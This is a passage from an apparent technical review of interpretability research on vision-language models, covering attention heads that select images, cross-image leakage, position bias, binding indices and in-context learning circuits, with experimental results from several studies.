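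Some of the shared heads' greater effect may come from stronger pointing, which makes the role of writing less certain. Park and colleagues removed the shared heads in order of their pointer score, and shared heads tend to be the better pointers. In InternVL3.5-8B, the first five shared heads rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7 as pointers, while the first five pointer-only heads rank 5, 6, 12, 13 and 15. Comparing shared and pointer-only heads with equal pointer scores would separate the effect of writing from that of pointing.

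Setting a head's whole output to zero also removes anything it carries between text tokens. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, therefore blocked only the links from the relevant passage or image to the question and the reply. They used long prompts that mixed text and images, and selected heads by the question's attention to the relevant item. Blocking these links still substantially reduced performance, which supports the view that such heads carry the evidence itself.

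### Heads that work together

Ranking heads one by one can miss heads that compensate for one another. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, found this problem with single-image inputs. They asked ten models to name the main object in a photograph, and blocked image information in one head at a time by replacing the image's keys and values in that head with averages from 100 other images. In 80% of cases, no single head in LLaVA-1.5-7B accounted for more than 5% of the change in the answer's logit.

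Their solution, head attribution, cuts off a random 75% of the heads, measures the logit, and repeats this 10,000 times for each photograph. A linear regression then estimates how much each head contributes:

$$\hat\pi(x)=x^{\top}\theta+b$$

Here $x$ has a 1 for each head that can still read the image and a 0 for each head that can't, $\hat\pi$ is the predicted logit on a scale from 0 (all heads cut off) to 1 (none cut off), and $\theta$ holds the heads' contributions. Suppose two heads both supply the word "dog" and either is enough. Cutting off only one changes nothing, so both seem useless when tested one at a time. In the random runs, the second head is cut off three quarters of the time, and the first one matters in those runs. The regression would give each head about three quarters of its full effect.

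This simple model explained 77% to 92% of the variation in the logit, depending on the network. The important heads were mostly in the middle and later layers. Their contributions did not correlate significantly with how much they attended to the image, and some early heads in the LLaVA models attended strongly to it but contributed little.

This is compatible with the success of pointer heads because the two studies measured attention differently. Kim, Kang and colleagues added up attention to the whole image and averaged it over all text tokens, which hides what a head does at any one word. Park and colleagues compared images with each other at the word that identifies the target. A head that attends heavily to every image would score high on the first measure but poorly on the second.

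Head attribution could also test the writer-only heads more thoroughly. Removing thirty of them leaves the shared heads in place, and those may be enough to produce the answer. Removing random sets of heads on Visual Haystacks would sometimes take out the shared heads and leave writer-only ones, which would show any contribution the writer-only heads can make without the shared ones. This takes considerable compute, about 0.8 GPU-hours per photograph even for one image and a 7-billion-parameter model.

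The two studies also looked at different receiving tokens. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Kim, Kang and colleagues found that image content went to the final token and to parts of "ASSISTANT", the marker that opens the model's turn, but no significant amount went to the question. When only those tokens could read the image, through the most important heads, the model kept 98% of the logit. The word "zebra" may be such a good place to look for pointer heads because it names something to find in the picture, which a question about "the main object" does not.

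### Why the same heads recur

InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B have different image encoders and training data but start from the same language model, Qwen3-8B. The two 4-billion-parameter models also share a language model. Counting heads with the same layer and head number, the top 100 pointer heads overlap as follows:

| Models | Same language model | Shared heads |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B | Yes | 86 |
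| InternVL3.5-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B | Yes | 80 |
| InternVL3.5-8B and InternVL3.5-4B | No | 85 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-4B | No | 85 |
| InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-4B | No | 82 |
| InternVL3.5-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B | No | 75 |

The obvious explanation for the first two rows is that the heads already had a similar function in the language model and training on images preserved it. Li, Wang and colleagues found direct evidence of this for text. Of the 58 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B that attended most to a relevant text passage, 46 were also among the top 58 in the text-only Qwen3-8B. Across six models, about half of the top heads for finding text were also top heads for finding images. Head 10 in layer 21 is not a strong example of this overlap. Park and colleagues ranked it only 118th for finding a number in text, though they caution that their text and image tests were not closely matched.

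Heads that rank similarly in two models may still do different work. In *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this by finding the 20 most important heads in one model and disabling the heads with the same numbers in another. The task was to draw a box around a described object in a single image. For Magma-8B and LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B, which both build on Llama 3, disabling the heads found in LLaVA-NeXT reduced Magma's accuracy from 68.8% to 0%, and disabling those found in Magma reduced LLaVA-NeXT's from 85.8% to 5.8%. Accuracy also fell sharply in the pair built on Qwen3-8B.

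Neither a shared language model nor the common layout of 36 layers and 32 heads can explain the other four rows of the table, where the overlap is almost as high. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, because swapping two heads together with all their weights leaves the layer's output unchanged. Two networks trained from unrelated starting points would therefore use head 10 for the same job only by chance. The 4B and 8B language models may share something in how they were made, such as weights that one inherited from the other. Park and colleagues don't identify the cause.

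One could test whether image selection comes from the language model by replacing each photograph in ICIR-MCQ with a written description and giving the prompt to the text-only Qwen3-8B. If head 10 in layer 21 already attended to the description of the zebra photograph, training on images would only have needed to turn pictures into a form the head could use.

### From the selected image to the answer

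Segment-level knockout can show that the candidates' content reaches the question or the options. Pointer heads also show which candidate is selected, at which word of the text, and in which layers. In ICIR-MCQ, information flows directly from the target image to a word in the answer options, which is consistent with the text-mediated route. The evidence for what happens next is weaker, because at the last token the strongest pointer heads kept only 34% to 61% of the accuracy they had at the category word.

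Models often seem to answer incorrectly even when one of their heads has found the right image. On Visual Haystacks with ten images, the best pointer head found the right image in about 80% of prompts, while the four models answered 66% to 68% of questions correctly. If a model guesses whenever it can't work out the answer, and half of those guesses are right, these scores mean it worked out only 32% to 36% of the answers. Difficulty judging a single photograph probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Wu, Biamby and colleagues found that models from 2024 already did about as well as a specialised object detector when there was only one image.

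One possible reason is that the model does not use all the information in its hidden states. In *Seen but Unsaid*, Qwen3-VL-8B matched identical squiggles across two images 41% of the time, but a classifier trained on the hidden state of the last token identified the right answer 64% of the time. Removing or amplifying the signal the classifier used changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. A pointer head's selection might likewise reach the last token in a form that has little effect on the answer.

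The position from which researchers read attention also affects which heads they find. Park, Choi and colleagues found that attention from the reply's tokens identified more important heads than attention from the prompt. For Qwen3-VL-8B, Kadir and Sonntag got better results by reading attention from the question than from the last token. The difference may come from the tasks. To write the coordinates of a box, the model may need to attend to the image again, while a short answer can rely on information already gathered at the question's tokens. Li, Wang and colleagues found that disabling their heads only while the model wrote its reply did much less damage than also disabling them while it read the prompt, so much of the search happens before the reply begins.

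### Comparisons, several targets and sounds

Matching two pictures requires attention from one to the other, whereas finding the image that contains a zebra requires matching a word to a picture. *Seen but Unsaid* identifies 32 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B and 16 in InternVL3.5-8B that carry the comparison between pictures. Blocking these heads disturbed the network in general. In Qwen3-VL-8B, it pushed hidden states outside their normal range of sizes for 53% of the squiggle items. A gentler test kept each head's total attention to the first image but spread it evenly or shuffled it among that image's tokens. Accuracy still fell by 15 to 32 points on identical shapes and on matching points in two views of the same scene, compared with at most 6.8 points when control heads were changed in the same way.

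Training can make these heads useful for matches that depend on meaning, such as the same body part on two different animals. Adjusting only the queries and keys of the 32 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B raised accuracy on such matches from 43.0% to 71.2%. But adjusting the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers raised it to 67.7%, so most of the gain did not depend on choosing the right heads.

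Questions with several target images need a different score. Visual Haystacks includes questions such as whether all the images with a truck also contain a dog, for which two or three images are relevant. The pointer score uses only the image with the most attention, so a head that attends to one truck image but not the other would count as correct. With two targets, it would be better to check whether the two images with the most attention are the right ones. Wu, Biamby and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply when the number of relevant images rose from one to two, even without any irrelevant images, so combining evidence is difficult in itself.

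The list of heads may also change with the length of the prompt. Li, Wang and colleagues compared the top heads for finding images in prompts of about 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, and only 60% were the same. Disabling the heads found in short prompts still reduced accuracy at finding images in long prompts to zero. Even so, a study of prompts with a hundred images should search for heads again instead of reusing those found with six.

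None of these experiments includes sound. In the prompts with four instruments and a recording, no word names the target, so the recording's tokens are the natural place to measure attention. A researcher could check whether any head there attends most to the photograph of the matching instrument, and repeat the test at the words of each answer option. Removing the best heads only at the recording's tokens would then show whether the flow of information from the photographs through the recording depends on a few heads that select the match, or on many heads that pass on something about every photograph.

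## Errors with several images: mixed content and position bias

A wrong answer can help show how information reached it. In cross-image leakage, a model attributes content from one picture to another, such as describing roses in a picture that contains only tulips because another picture in the prompt contains roses. In position bias, a model picks a picture because of its place in the prompt, such as the seventh, and the pictures' content has little influence on the choice. Both errors lower accuracy on the same benchmarks, so telling them apart requires specially designed tests.

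### A choice between three captions

*Mitigating Cross-Image Information Leakage in Multi-Image Understanding with Large Vision-Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested for leakage with 500 pairs of images. For one target image in each pair, the model chose among the right caption (for example, "yellow tulips"), the other image's caption ("red roses") and a merged caption ("yellow tulips and red roses").

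Qwen2.5-VL-3B favoured the right caption when given only the target image, but with both images the probabilities of all three captions centred near one third. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the merged caption more often with two images than with one. Qwen3-VL-8B chose it less often, but its accuracy still fell from 85.3% to 76.7%.

Only the 7B result clearly indicates mixing. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the right caption lost 8.6 points and the merged caption also lost some, so the other image's caption must have gained more than 8.6 points. This model's extra errors came from describing the wrong image rather than blending the two. The 3B model may simply have been choosing at random. A fourth caption naming something in neither image would help distinguish random choice from mixing, because a model choosing at random would pick it about as often as the others, while a model that mixes two images would rarely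 pick it.

Similar errors occur within a single image. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which models had to describe one panel of a visual puzzle but combined elements from neighbouring panels.

### Where the mixing happens

Content could mix in the image tokens, because the second image's tokens can attend to the first image's. It could also mix in the text tokens, because the question and the reply can attend to both images. The causal mask helps separate these cases, because it prevents the first image's tokens from containing any information from the second image.

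*Enhancing Multi-Image Understanding through Delimiter Token Scaling* gives an example in which Qwen2.5-VL described both images as showing a man riding a bicycle, when only the second did. The first image's tokens can't have contained information about the bicycle, so the model must have attributed it to the first image at a later point in the prompt. Park and colleagues show a similar case in which a model's description included both bananas and oranges, whichever of two images it was asked to describe.

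These are only examples, but the idea could be tested simply. If leakage happened mainly in the image tokens, models should make many more errors on questions about the second image than on questions about the first. Equal error rates would suggest that it happened mainly in the text. The blocking experiments by Huynh and colleagues also suggest that the text is the main location, since hiding irrelevant images from the text corrected far more errors than cutting the links between images.

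Park and colleagues looked directly for mixing in the image tokens. They averaged each image's final hidden states and measured how similar the averages were for different images in a prompt, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the similarity was 0.340 when the model processed each image alone and 0.366 when it processed them together. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it hardly changed (0.336 and 0.335). Yet Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose more merged captions than Qwen3-VL-8B, so this measure is a poor indicator of the errors. Final hidden states may also be the wrong ones to measure, because no later layer uses them.

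### Covering the other images with noise

Park and colleagues' remedy, FOCUS, needs no training. With $N$ images, it runs the model $N+1$ times. In run $i$, image $i$ stays clean and random noise partly or fully replaces the others. In the last run, noise covers every image. The method then combines the scores before the softmax:

$$\ell_{\text{final}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\ell_i-\alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}}\right)$$

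The subtraction is there to remove whatever the noise itself contributes, and $\alpha$ sets its strength.

FOCUS helped most on tests like Winoground, in which the model is given two images and two captions and scores a point only if it picks the right image for each caption. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score rose from 39.75% to 58.5%. For five of the six main models, including this one, the best setting on Winoground replaced the other image entirely with noise, so the model never received the two images together. Since the models did better this way, the second image does harm on this task, and the model can judge each image well enough by itself.

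However, the harm may not come from leakage. A model that always picks the first image scores 0% on this test, and one that picks at random scores 25%. InternVL3-2B scored 6.25% without FOCUS and 27.25% with it, so FOCUS may only have weakened a preference for one position. Such a preference would show up in the noise-only run, because that run contains no image content. With the setting chosen for this model ($\alpha=0.6$), the subtraction would remove about 60% of that preference.

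The published ablation is too small to show which step matters. Validation accuracy was 76.2% with the full method, 71.4% without the masking and 61.9% without the subtraction, which match 16, 15 and 13 correct answers out of 21.

On broader benchmarks, FOCUS used weaker noise and improved scores less. With it, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score rose from 50.5% to 52.3% on MIRB, which tests comparison and reasoning across images. When Park and colleagues had the model answer for each image separately and then combine its answers, it scored only 38.2%. Many of these questions require using the images together, so a remedy can't simply isolate each image.

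### More images, more tokens and more links

In *More Images, More Problems?*, Das, Bulat and colleagues (2026) separately varied the number of images, the length of the input and the links between images. They built a benchmark, MIMIC, from labelled photographs. In its counting task, the model must give the exact number of objects, such as dogs, across a set of images, some of which contain none.

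When only one image contained the object, increasing the number of irrelevant images from 1 to 34 lowered LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy from 79.0% to 66.5%. When two images contained it, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 12.5%. The model seems to have particular trouble combining evidence from several images, since leakage from the irrelevant images alone would not obviously cause a much larger drop in the second case. Accuracy also fell when the same number of objects was distributed differently across the images.

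A long prompt may cause some of these errors by itself. Das and colleagues averaged neighbouring image tokens to shorten the visual input without changing the number of images. Reducing the input to between a quarter and an eighth of its length substantially improved counting, without any retraining. Blurring the images while keeping all the tokens brought no such gain, so the improvement came from the shorter sequence, not the loss of detail. LLaVA-OneVision performed best when the whole set of images took up about as many tokens as one or two images normally do. It may therefore perform poorly on sequences longer than most of those it was trained on.

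They also trained LLaVA-OneVision on new multi-image examples, and in some versions stopped each image's tokens from reading other images. Text could still read every image. In the smallest model, which has 24 layers, accuracy at naming the object common to all images was:

| Layers in which images can't read each other | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.0% |
| First 12 | 62.5% |
| Last 12 | 68.9% |
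| All | 64.5% |

The links between images are useful in the early layers but hardly needed in the later ones. This fits the attention weights that Das and colleagues observed, where image tokens attended to other images mostly in the early layers and to their own image in the later ones.

After training on the same kind of data, the small model averaged 41.2% on six other existing benchmarks with late links between images cut, and 42.7% with all links open. If those links caused many errors, cutting them should have raised the average. The comparison is not exact, because training also updated fewer weights in the version with cut links. The 7-billion-parameter model improved from 41.7% to 51.3% on MuirBench with late links cut, but Das and colleagues did not train a version with all links open for comparison, so the new training data could account for the whole gain.

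### Markers as labels

*Enhancing Multi-Image Understanding through Delimiter Token Scaling* strengthens the marker tokens at the edges of each image to reduce mixing between images. Removing these markers lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on Mantis-Eval, a multi-image benchmark, from 59.9% to 53.5%. Replacing them with another special token gave 53.9%, so having just any token at the boundary is not enough.

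According to the paper, each image's tokens attend strongly to that image's own marker, which adds a shared term to all of them:

$$\text{attention output}=p_d\,v_d+\text{contributions from other tokens}$$

Here $p_d$ is the attention weight on the marker and $v_d$ is its value vector. For the tokens of a third image, the third marker's term was about 15 times as large as the second's and 30 times as large as the first's. The paper calls this tagging. The marker must be the one at the start of the image. That marker can't carry the image's content, so it could serve as a pure label.

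The labels must differ for the model to tell the images apart. Every start marker is the same token, so its hidden state can vary only with its position and the preceding text and images. The size of the shared term shows that an image's tokens receive a common signal, but it doesn't show that this signal differs enough between images for the model to distinguish the third from the second.

The remedy multiplies the markers' hidden states by a factor greater than one. In an example with three images, the third image's attention to the other two roughly halved, while attention within it hardly changed. The text's attention to the images fell by about 10%. Accuracy changed as follows:

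| Model | Mantis-Eval | MuirBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 59.9 → 63.1 | 37.3 → 42.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.7 → 69.1 | 45.2 → 48.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 67.3 → 69.1 | 36.9 → 36.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 62.2 → 64.1 | 35.0 → 35.4 |

Mantis-Eval has only 217 questions, so a rise from 59.9% to 63.1% is seven more correct answers. The same model's gain on MuirBench is more convincing, at about 130 more correct answers out of 2,600, but InternVL3-8B gained almost nothing on that benchmark.

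Two controls make it less likely that the gain comes from large activations in general. Scaling the first token of the prompt raised Mantis-Eval accuracy only to 60.4%, and scaling a substitute token in the markers' place gave 53.0%. The markers clearly matter, but it is less clear whether scaling them helps by reducing attention between images or by strengthening the labels. Scaling only the keys, which attracts attention to the markers, gave 62.7%, while scaling only the values, which strengthens what the markers pass on, gave 61.3%, a difference of three questions.

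The bicycle example suggests that labels play some part. With scaled markers, the model correctly placed the cyclist in the second image only. The first image's tokens never contained information about the cyclist, so less attention between images can't have removed it. A more natural explanation is that the scaled markers made the two images easier to tell apart when the text tokens attended to them.

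### Binding indices

Models also need labels to keep objects apart within one image. A picture of a red square and a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as one of a blue square and a red circle. To distinguish the two pictures, the model has to represent which colour belongs to which shape, which is called binding. One solution is an index, a signal that stands for "the second item" whatever that item is. Feng and Steinhardt found such signals in text models.

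Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found position-based indices in Qwen2-VL-7B. As in the panel experiments described earlier, the last token first held the location of the requested object and then its features. Patching individual attention heads showed that heads in layers 18 to 21 supply the location and heads mostly in layers 21 to 27 use it to retrieve the features.

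They then edited the index without changing the objects. For two places $A$ and $B$ in a grid, they calculated the average difference $D_{A\to B}$ between the keys of the image tokens at $B$ and at $A$. Averaging over many pictures removes most of what is specific to any one object and leaves what is specific to the place. They exchanged the two places' indices:

$$K_A'=K_A+D_{A\to B},\qquad K_B'=K_B-D_{A\to B}$$

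When asked for the colour of the shape at $A$, the model now gave the colour at $B$. The swap worked 93% to 99% of the time in the layers that retrieve features and far less often in earlier layers.

The same study linked weak indices to errors. In grids where objects shared colours and shapes, the model's hidden states carried less information about position, and it more often failed to name the missing object in a caption. Assouel and colleagues replaced the last token's state at layer 18 with an average from easier pictures in which the missing object was in the same place:

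| Grid | Distinct objects | Objects that share features | Shared features, state replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 by 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The replacement closed about half of the gap. Some improvement was expected, since the replacement gave the model a clean signal for the correct place. The remaining half is more surprising and suggests that the model also has trouble retrieving the right features once it has the location.

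*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* finds that, in pictures of three objects in a row or column, the order information comes mainly from the vision encoder, which spreads it over the background as well as the objects. Swapping the whole strips around two squares between pictures reliably changed the answer, but swapping only the squares' tokens did not. When the researchers removed the encoder's order information, accuracy dropped but stayed above chance, because the language model built order information of its own in its middle layers.

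Strengthening the encoder's signal corrected many of the models' errors on photographs. The researchers added the directions that encode order to every image token, and asked whether one object was left of, right of, above or below another. This corrected 40% of Gemma-3-4B's errors and 54% of Qwen2-VL-2B's, compared with 10% and 13% for random directions. They adjusted the strength for each question, which favours both the order directions and the random ones, but the gains persisted when they chose the strength on separate examples.

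Both studies concern objects within one image, so applying their account to several images is a conjecture. The encoder is the main source of order information within an image, but it normally processes each image separately, so its output doesn't show whether an image comes first or third in the prompt. The language model would have to create the index itself from token positions, the surrounding text and perhaps the start markers. If the resulting index is weaker, models should confuse images more easily than objects, especially when the images look alike. Park and colleagues' image pairs did look alike, since they came from a dataset in which the two images differ only slightly.

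The key swap could test the conjecture. A researcher could calculate the average difference between the keys of first and second images, swap it between the two images in a prompt with a cat and then a dog, and ask which animal the first image shows. If the answer changed from the cat to the dog, that would mean the model uses an index for whole images.

### Preferences for certain positions

A model that indexes its images well should find any of them equally well, whatever their position. *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking one question about 5 to 20 images and requiring a list of answers, one per image. With 20 images, OpenFlamingo was right 50.2% of the time about the last image but only 36.8% about the first, barely above the 34.5% expected from guessing. Most open models did better on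 late images, while GPT-4o did better on the first and last images than on those in the middle.

*Lost at the End* (2026) describes a bias towards early items in question answering with retrieved material, so the preference for late images is not universal. Tian and colleagues' format also has a weakness, because the last image's answer comes last in the list, after the model has already written many answers of the right form. Asking for the list in reverse would separate the effect of an image's place in the prompt from the effect of its answer's place in the reply.

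Tian and colleagues suspected that the causal mask caused the position bias. The same mask underlies the idea that a reference collects content because it comes late. They tried two other masks, one that stopped images from attending to each other and one that let every image attend to every other. Both made accuracy more even across positions but also lowered it. A model that is close to guessing everywhere also has similar accuracy at every position, so this result alone is weak evidence about the cause.

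Tian and colleagues' remedy, SoFA, provides better evidence. In every second layer, it uses a mix of the causal mask and a mask that allows attention in both directions. At the halfway setting, early images give later ones half the attention they would give under the two-way mask. On tasks where the order of the images should not matter, Tian and colleagues compared the answers for the best and worst orders. For Idefics2 on the BLINK benchmark, SoFA reduced the share of questions with conflicting answers from 41.6% to 12.4% and raised average accuracy from 46.9% to 48.6%. This shows that one-way attention between images contributes to the bias in that model.

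The result has not carried over well to other models and tasks. *Logit-Attention Divergence* (Xian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that SoFA lowered LLaVA-OneVision-8B's accuracy at picking one of four images from 67.5% to 59.7%, and made almost no difference with eight. Park and colleagues had to write their own version of SoFA, and with it LLaVA-OneVision-7B's score on MIRB fell from 48.0% to 42.9%. They conclude that position bias and leakage are separate problems, since a fix for one did not help with the other. That may be true, but SoFA's failure is poor evidence for it, because SoFA did not fix position bias in Xian and colleagues' tests either.

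### Attention on the right image, answer for another

Xian and colleagues gave models a caption and several photographs, and asked for the number of the matching photograph. With eight photographs, LLaVA-OneVision-8B answered "7" in 48.96% of prompts and was right about 99% of the time when the matching photograph was seventh. It never answered "4", so it was always wrong when the match was fourth. Its overall accuracy was 31.6%.

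How the photographs are labelled may matter as well as their position. With four photographs and answers such as "first" and "second", the model favoured the first photograph, choosing it 43.7% of the time. These two results also come from tests with different numbers of photographs, so they don't isolate the effect of the labels. But some of the apparent position bias may be a preference for a particular answer token, which a new mask between images would not remove.

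Xian and colleagues then compared the answer with the last token's attention. In their illustration, the matching photograph was in fourth place. Attention peaked there, but the model's highest score went to the third. They call this logit–attention divergence. The illustration averages only five samples, so the follow-up on 1,000 samples is much more important. It reads attention as follows:

1. Add up the last token's attention to each photograph, averaged over all heads in a layer.
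2. Keep the two layers with the most attention to photographs.
3. Compare each photograph's share with the average share for its place.

The averages come from five extra examples, rotated so that the matching photograph appears in every place. If $a_k^{\ell}$ is the attention to photograph $k$ in layer $\ell$ and $\bar a_k^{\ell}$ is the average for that place, the score is

$$s_k=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{\ell}\left(\log a_k^{\ell}-\log\bar a_k^{\ell}\right)$$

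Suppose the eighth photograph receives 0.09 of the attention in both layers and the fourth receives 0.04. If the averages for those positions are 0.10 and 0.02, the eighth receives slightly less than usual and the fourth receives twice its usual amount. The corrected score therefore selects the fourth photograph, whereas raw attention selects the eighth.

The table shows how often each method found the matching photograph. The "similar" sets contain photographs that look much like the right one.

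| Photographs | Model's answer | Raw attention | Attention, baseline removed | Full correction | Answers averaged over rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, random | 67.5% | 91.1% | 96.1% | 98.7% | 99.0% |
| 8, random | 31.6% | 80.8% | 91.2% | 94.9% | 92.9% |
| 4, similar | 49.6% | 42.4% | 64.4% | 71.1% | 74.3% |
| 8, similar | 24.9% | 32.8% | 48.5% | 55.3% | 60.2% |

The full correction uses attention to estimate the matching photograph's position, then removes the bias that the model usually shows when the match is there. It assumes that this bias never favours the correct position, which pushes the result towards the photograph identified from attention. Its success therefore shows mainly that attention contains information about the match's position, without showing that this information reached the output.

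For the method in the last column, the researchers rotated the photographs through every position, ran the model each time and averaged the scores that each photograph received. This method uses no attention weights, yet it raises accuracy with eight random photographs from 31.6% to 92.9%. The model's output must therefore already contain evidence for the right photograph, which means that at least some of the relevant information gets from the photographs to the output. In any single run, a stronger preference for certain answers hides that evidence.

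This preference for certain numbers changes with the position of the right photograph, so it is more than a fixed bonus. A method that estimates one constant preference and removes it from every prompt reached only 41.5% with eight random photographs. Xian and colleagues found that the model's scores were nearly the same whether the match was sixth, seventh or eighth.

The gap between attention and answer also depends on the task. Among six other multi-image tasks, the gap was largest on a test of spotting forged images, where corrected attention reached 86.0% and the model's answers reached 35.0%. On the other five, attention scored between 0.8 points lower and 3.5 points higher than the answers.

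### Why attention works here and fails elsewhere

These results seem to conflict with the earlier evidence that attention is an unreliable guide to what matters, largely because the studies used attention for different purposes.

Xian and colleagues used attention to choose among four or eight whole images. Pruning methods use it to choose individual tokens, and in the RI-Prune tests two of these methods did little better than random selection. Choosing an image is easier because attention to an uninformative patch of the right image still counts towards that image. A pruning method would keep that patch in place of a useful one.

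Subtracting the baseline for each image position also makes a large difference. With four similar photographs, raw attention was worse than the model's own answers, and the correction added 22 points. The subtraction removes much of the effect of attention sinks, as in the experiment with the fruit and the puzzle, and much of the preference for the first or last image. Tian and colleagues found that raw attention in the final layer mostly went to the last images. Their task needed an answer for every image, so no single image was the right one to attend to. They probably saw much the same kind of baseline that Xian and colleagues subtract.

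A few informative heads can be enough to make the matching image detectable in a layer's average attention. Most heads select the right image at close to the chance rate, while the best pointer heads do so in most prompts. Suppose that 3 of a layer's 32 heads each give the matching photograph 0.2 more attention than usual, and the other heads don't change. The layer's average attention to that photograph rises by only $3\times0.2/32\approx0.019$. If its usual share is 0.05, this is an increase of more than a third, which is easy to detect once the baseline is removed. In a raw attention map, a last image with a usual share of 0.10 would still look more important. Reading only the best heads should give a clearer signal than averaging the whole layer.

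Even when the last token attends to the matching photograph, that attention may not cause the answer. The model could already have identified the match at the caption's tokens, which come after the photographs, and the last token's attention might only reflect that earlier choice. In the prompts with sounds and pictures, blocking the last token from attending to the candidates had almost no effect. Applying the same block in Xian and colleagues' task, while averaging over rotations to remove the position bias, would show whether the last token needs to attend to the matching photograph. If accuracy with eight random photographs stayed near 93%, the information from the photographs would have to be reaching the answer through the caption or other text.

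## How worked examples in the prompt reach the answer

An interleaved prompt can also contain several worked examples, each an image followed by its answer, and then a new image for which the model must give the answer. When a model learns a task from such examples without any change to its weights, researchers call it in-context learning.

In the instrument prompt, the model had to find one item and report its letter. Worked examples can require the model to infer a rule from how each picture relates to its answer, then apply that rule to a new picture. In operator induction, a common test, one example might show "2 ? 3" with the answer 6 and another "4 ? 2" with the answer 8. If the new picture shows "3 ? 5", the model should answer 15, though neither 15 nor the word "multiply" appears in the prompt.

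Under a causal mask, the content of an example image has three basic routes:

- Example image → Example answer → Last, where the answer's tokens collect content from the picture before them
- Example image → New image → Last, where the examples change how the model represents the new picture
- Example image → Last, the direct route

A rule may also be harder to locate than a fact about one item. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) reports that in text models, changing the hidden state at one position did not switch the task the model had inferred, although researchers have used similar interventions to locate specific sites for factual recall. If several positions hold the rule, blocking any single link may have little effect.

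### Matching an item and copying its label

The best-understood case is simpler, because the right answer is one of the labels already in the prompt. Suppose the prompt shows a violin labelled "dax", a drum labelled "wug" and a flute labelled "zup", followed by a photograph of another drum. Two attention heads in different layers can produce the answer:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head lets each label read the item just before it. The hidden state of "wug" now also contains "drum".
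2. In a later layer, an induction head at the new photograph compares "drum" with the keys of the three labels. If "wug" scores 4 and the others score 0, "wug" gets 96% of the attention among the three.
3. The same head copies the label's identity to the output, and the model predicts "wug".

Elhage and colleagues (2021) identified induction heads, and Olsson and colleagues (2022) were the first to study them extensively, according to *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025). The mechanism needs two layers because the label and the new item share no information at the start, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains. Induction heads differ from the heads that select an image, which Park and colleagues identified by their attention from a word to a picture.

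With real photographs, the token just before the label is only the last image patch or an end marker. The label token would have to attend to the whole image, or the image's content would first have to collect in that preceding token.

In text models, information from a whole sentence has to reach the label. Gao and Gao (2026) traced how this works in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, using prompts that paired sentences from two classes, such as complaints and compliments, with arbitrary labels. In Qwen3-4B, about 20 attention heads in the middle layers wrote each sentence's class into the label after it, and about 90 heads in the upper layers matched the new sentence to those labels.

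Gao and Gao used patching to separate information about the labels from information about the example sentences. When they swapped the labels throughout the prompt, the value vectors at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 carried 86% of the effect. When they replaced one example sentence with one from the other class, the keys at those tokens carried about 82%. Replacing it with a sentence from the same class had almost no effect, so the model used the sentence's class from the label token rather than the particular sentence.

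This lookup depends on repeated labels. When no label occurred twice, the reading heads attended mostly to the attention sink at the start of the prompt, and the model did not favour any label. The three-pair example above has no repeated label, so it illustrates the principle but might not trigger this circuit in Qwen3-4B.

Function-vector heads, an alternative to induction heads, carry a compact description of the task to the new item. According to *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026), Yin and Steinhardt found that they drive few-shot learning more than induction heads do. Operator induction needs a mechanism like this, because a head that copies labels can't output 15 when no example has that label.

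### Small transformers with two modalities

Huang, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on artificial data to see how the lookup extends to a second modality. Each prompt had eight examples, each consisting of an item from one modality, a matching item from the other and their shared label. A new pair of items followed. The items were vectors drawn from clusters, one per class. The tests used either new classes or familiar classes with swapped labels, so memorised answers could not help.

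The researchers first trained the model on the first modality alone, with 8,192 classes, then added the second modality through a small projector. Just 256 classes in the second modality were enough for good in-context learning. They conclude that the first stage builds the lookup circuit, and the second stage only has to map new inputs into a form this circuit can use. Most vision-language models are built in a similar order, starting from a trained text model.

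When Huang and colleagues trained on both modalities together from scratch, the asymmetry reversed. With each class appearing four times per prompt, increasing the number of classes in the second modality from 2,048 to 8,192 raised accuracy from 56–59% to 88–96%. Increasing the number in the first modality had no consistent effect. They attribute the reversal to position, because the second item comes right before the label, where a previous-token head can attend to it. Swapping the two items would test this explanation.

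They also measured induction strength, the average attention that the new item gives to the labels $P$ of examples from its own class:

$$\text{induction strength}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{j\in P}A_{\text{new},\,j}$$

Across training runs with two modalities, this measure in the second layer correlated with accuracy at 0.70, the highest of any measure tested. Knockouts support a causal link, since accuracy fell from 97.0% to 19.9% without the strongest previous-token head and to 6.2% without the strongest induction head.

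Those drops are larger than a failed match would explain. Under the default settings, each prompt contained only two classes, so a model picking between the two labels at random would be right about half the time. The damaged models no longer reliably chose a label from the prompt.

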